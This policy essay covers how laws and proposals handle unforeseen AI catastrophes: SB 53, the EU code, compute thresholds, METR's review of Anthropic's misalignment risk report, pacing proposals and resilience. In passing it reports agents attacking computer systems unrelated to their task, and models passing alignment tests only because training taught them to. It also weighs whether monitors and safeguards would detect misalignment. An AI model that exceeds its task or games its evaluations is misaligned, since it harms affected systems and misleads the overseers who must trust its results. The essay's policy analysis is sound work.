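California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to create certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An AI that killed people by an unknown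 method could fall under the parts about murder and control, but the risk must also have been "foreseeable". In negligence cases, courts often ask only whether someone could have foreseen the general type of harm, not the exact way it happened. If they read SB 53 the same way, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had thought of the method.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, names four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must then write scenarios of how each risk they identify might lead to harm. The wider search helps with dangers that a diligent developer would find, but a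 danger that nobody can describe in a specific scenario drops out at this stage.

Two other duties partly fill the gap: developers have to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Engineers add margins to bridges for the same reason. A strong bridge will survive a heavier lorry than anyone planned for, but it may not survive a kind of stress that nobody considered, such as the wind-driven twisting that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940.

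Both laws use the amount of computation used to train a model to help decide which models to cover. This is a crude measure of general ability, so regulators can apply it without knowing what the danger is. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's limit is 10²⁶. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit will miss a growing number of capable models.

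### Reassurance from weak models

The best outside check on the present danger is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

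METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Some critics doubt that METR is independent or well staffed enough to restrain Anthropic. Anthropic did allow such an unflattering review to be published, which counts somewhat in favour of the arrangement, but it might not allow a harsher one.

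The conclusion can go out of date quickly. Suppose that *C* is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *A* the chance that such a model would try, and *F* the chance that safeguards would then fail:

risk = C × A × F

If *C* is 1% and the other two factors are 10% and 50%, all made-up values, the risk is 0.05%. If better training raises *C* to 60% and the others stay the same, the risk becomes 3%, sixty times as high. A developer that has relied on a small *C* therefore has to show that *A* or *F* is small before *C* grows, and METR found claims about those two factors poorly supported.

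When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic model in March, it judged the risk "very low but not negligible", partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By August Anthropic had raised its own rating from "very low" to "low". A clean record is also weak evidence about a more capable successor, which might be able to do things its predecessor could not. It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish a good one from a much better one, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

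Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but the company expects later ones to add monitoring, restricted access and evidence that models lack the tendency to deceive. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for producing such evidence. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass.

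When evaluators judge that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, they are thinking of the routes they know about. A route they haven't foreseen might require less ability, which makes their judgment even less reassuring.

### Slowing down by measured capability

Slowing development would keep *C* small for longer while researchers worked on the other two numbers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons to slow down. First, AI is increasingly building its successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. This danger has been specified, although Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The concern about AI building AI applies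 to dangers that nobody has specified.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting shared limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI self-improvement, but rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

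Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. Karpf points out that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and argues that evaluators without such backing will either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs at the company. This objection is about who enforces a slowdown, so it favors Amodei's proposed legislation over voluntary promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of that legislation but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

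A speed limit also needs a measure of speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before companies train it to be a useful assistant. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th one a probability *pᵢ*, then

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^L

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based on loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and on other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This suits an unspecified threat better than most proposals because companies could apply the limits without knowing what a model might do.

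Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns in later reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies could try to relabel that work as something else, so the proposal errs towards counting too much. But the limit would not directly restrict improvements to algorithms. In an illustrative example from Anthropic, freezing computing power would reduce a year's growth from 9-fold to 3-fold. This would halve the pace of progress, since 3-fold growth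 takes two years to reach 9-fold.

### Preparing for harms of any kind

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. A resilient society limits the damage when something goes wrong and recovers afterwards, whatever the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan argued earlier that restricting AI to a few companies can make society less resilient, because it creates single points of failure and leaves defenders without the tools attackers may have.

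General defences work best when many causes produce the same kind of damage. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of airborne diseases, including new ones. Hospitals that can switch to paper records and backup generators can cope with a cyberattack, a storm or a software fault. Food reserves help after any disaster that ruins harvests or stops trade.

General monitoring can also reveal a danger nobody was looking for. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. They could detect the thinning because the Survey had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that industrial chemicals were destroying it.

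But ozone loss took years, and no attacker was trying to hide it. An intelligent attacker could study a society's defences and choose a harm they don't cover, which is what Yudkowsky expects a capable agent to do. Resilience also depends on having enough survivors, time and working institutions to respond. It would help little against a recipe for ruin that worked everywhere within days. It also wouldn't help much if people gradually handed control to AI, because the institutions that should warn of the danger might be the ones handing it over.

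Resilience works well against moderately severe surprises and least well against extinction. Unlike slowing AI development, it also helps with pandemics and power cuts, so it is useful even if AI poses no undiscovered danger.

### The costs of acting and of doing nothing

Delaying AI could lead to many deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But a slowdown that reduced the chance of losing all eight billion people by 0.075 percentage points would save 6 million lives on average.

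That is a very small reduction, so the calculation seems to favour delay, but nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve it. Delay could increase the danger if less careful developers or authoritarian governments caught up. The same calculation would also justify every further year of delay, because no evidence could ever rule out a remaining undiscovered danger. Governments could use a threat that nobody can describe to justify surveillance, and leading companies could use it to keep out competitors.

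Ignoring the threat also has drawbacks, which are harder to see in advance. Frameworks and laws built around named dangers would not cover a new one until somebody had recognised it. With most technologies, people can learn from the first accident and repair the damage, but they could do neither if it caused human extinction. Waiting also makes later action harder, because companies and governments will be less willing to restrict AI once they depend on it.

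A slowdown tied to a milestone avoids some of the drawbacks on both sides. Pachocki's proposal, for example, would let development continue once companies could monitor their models well enough, so nobody would have to prove that no danger remained. The companies and their critics would still have to agree on how good the monitoring must be and who decides.
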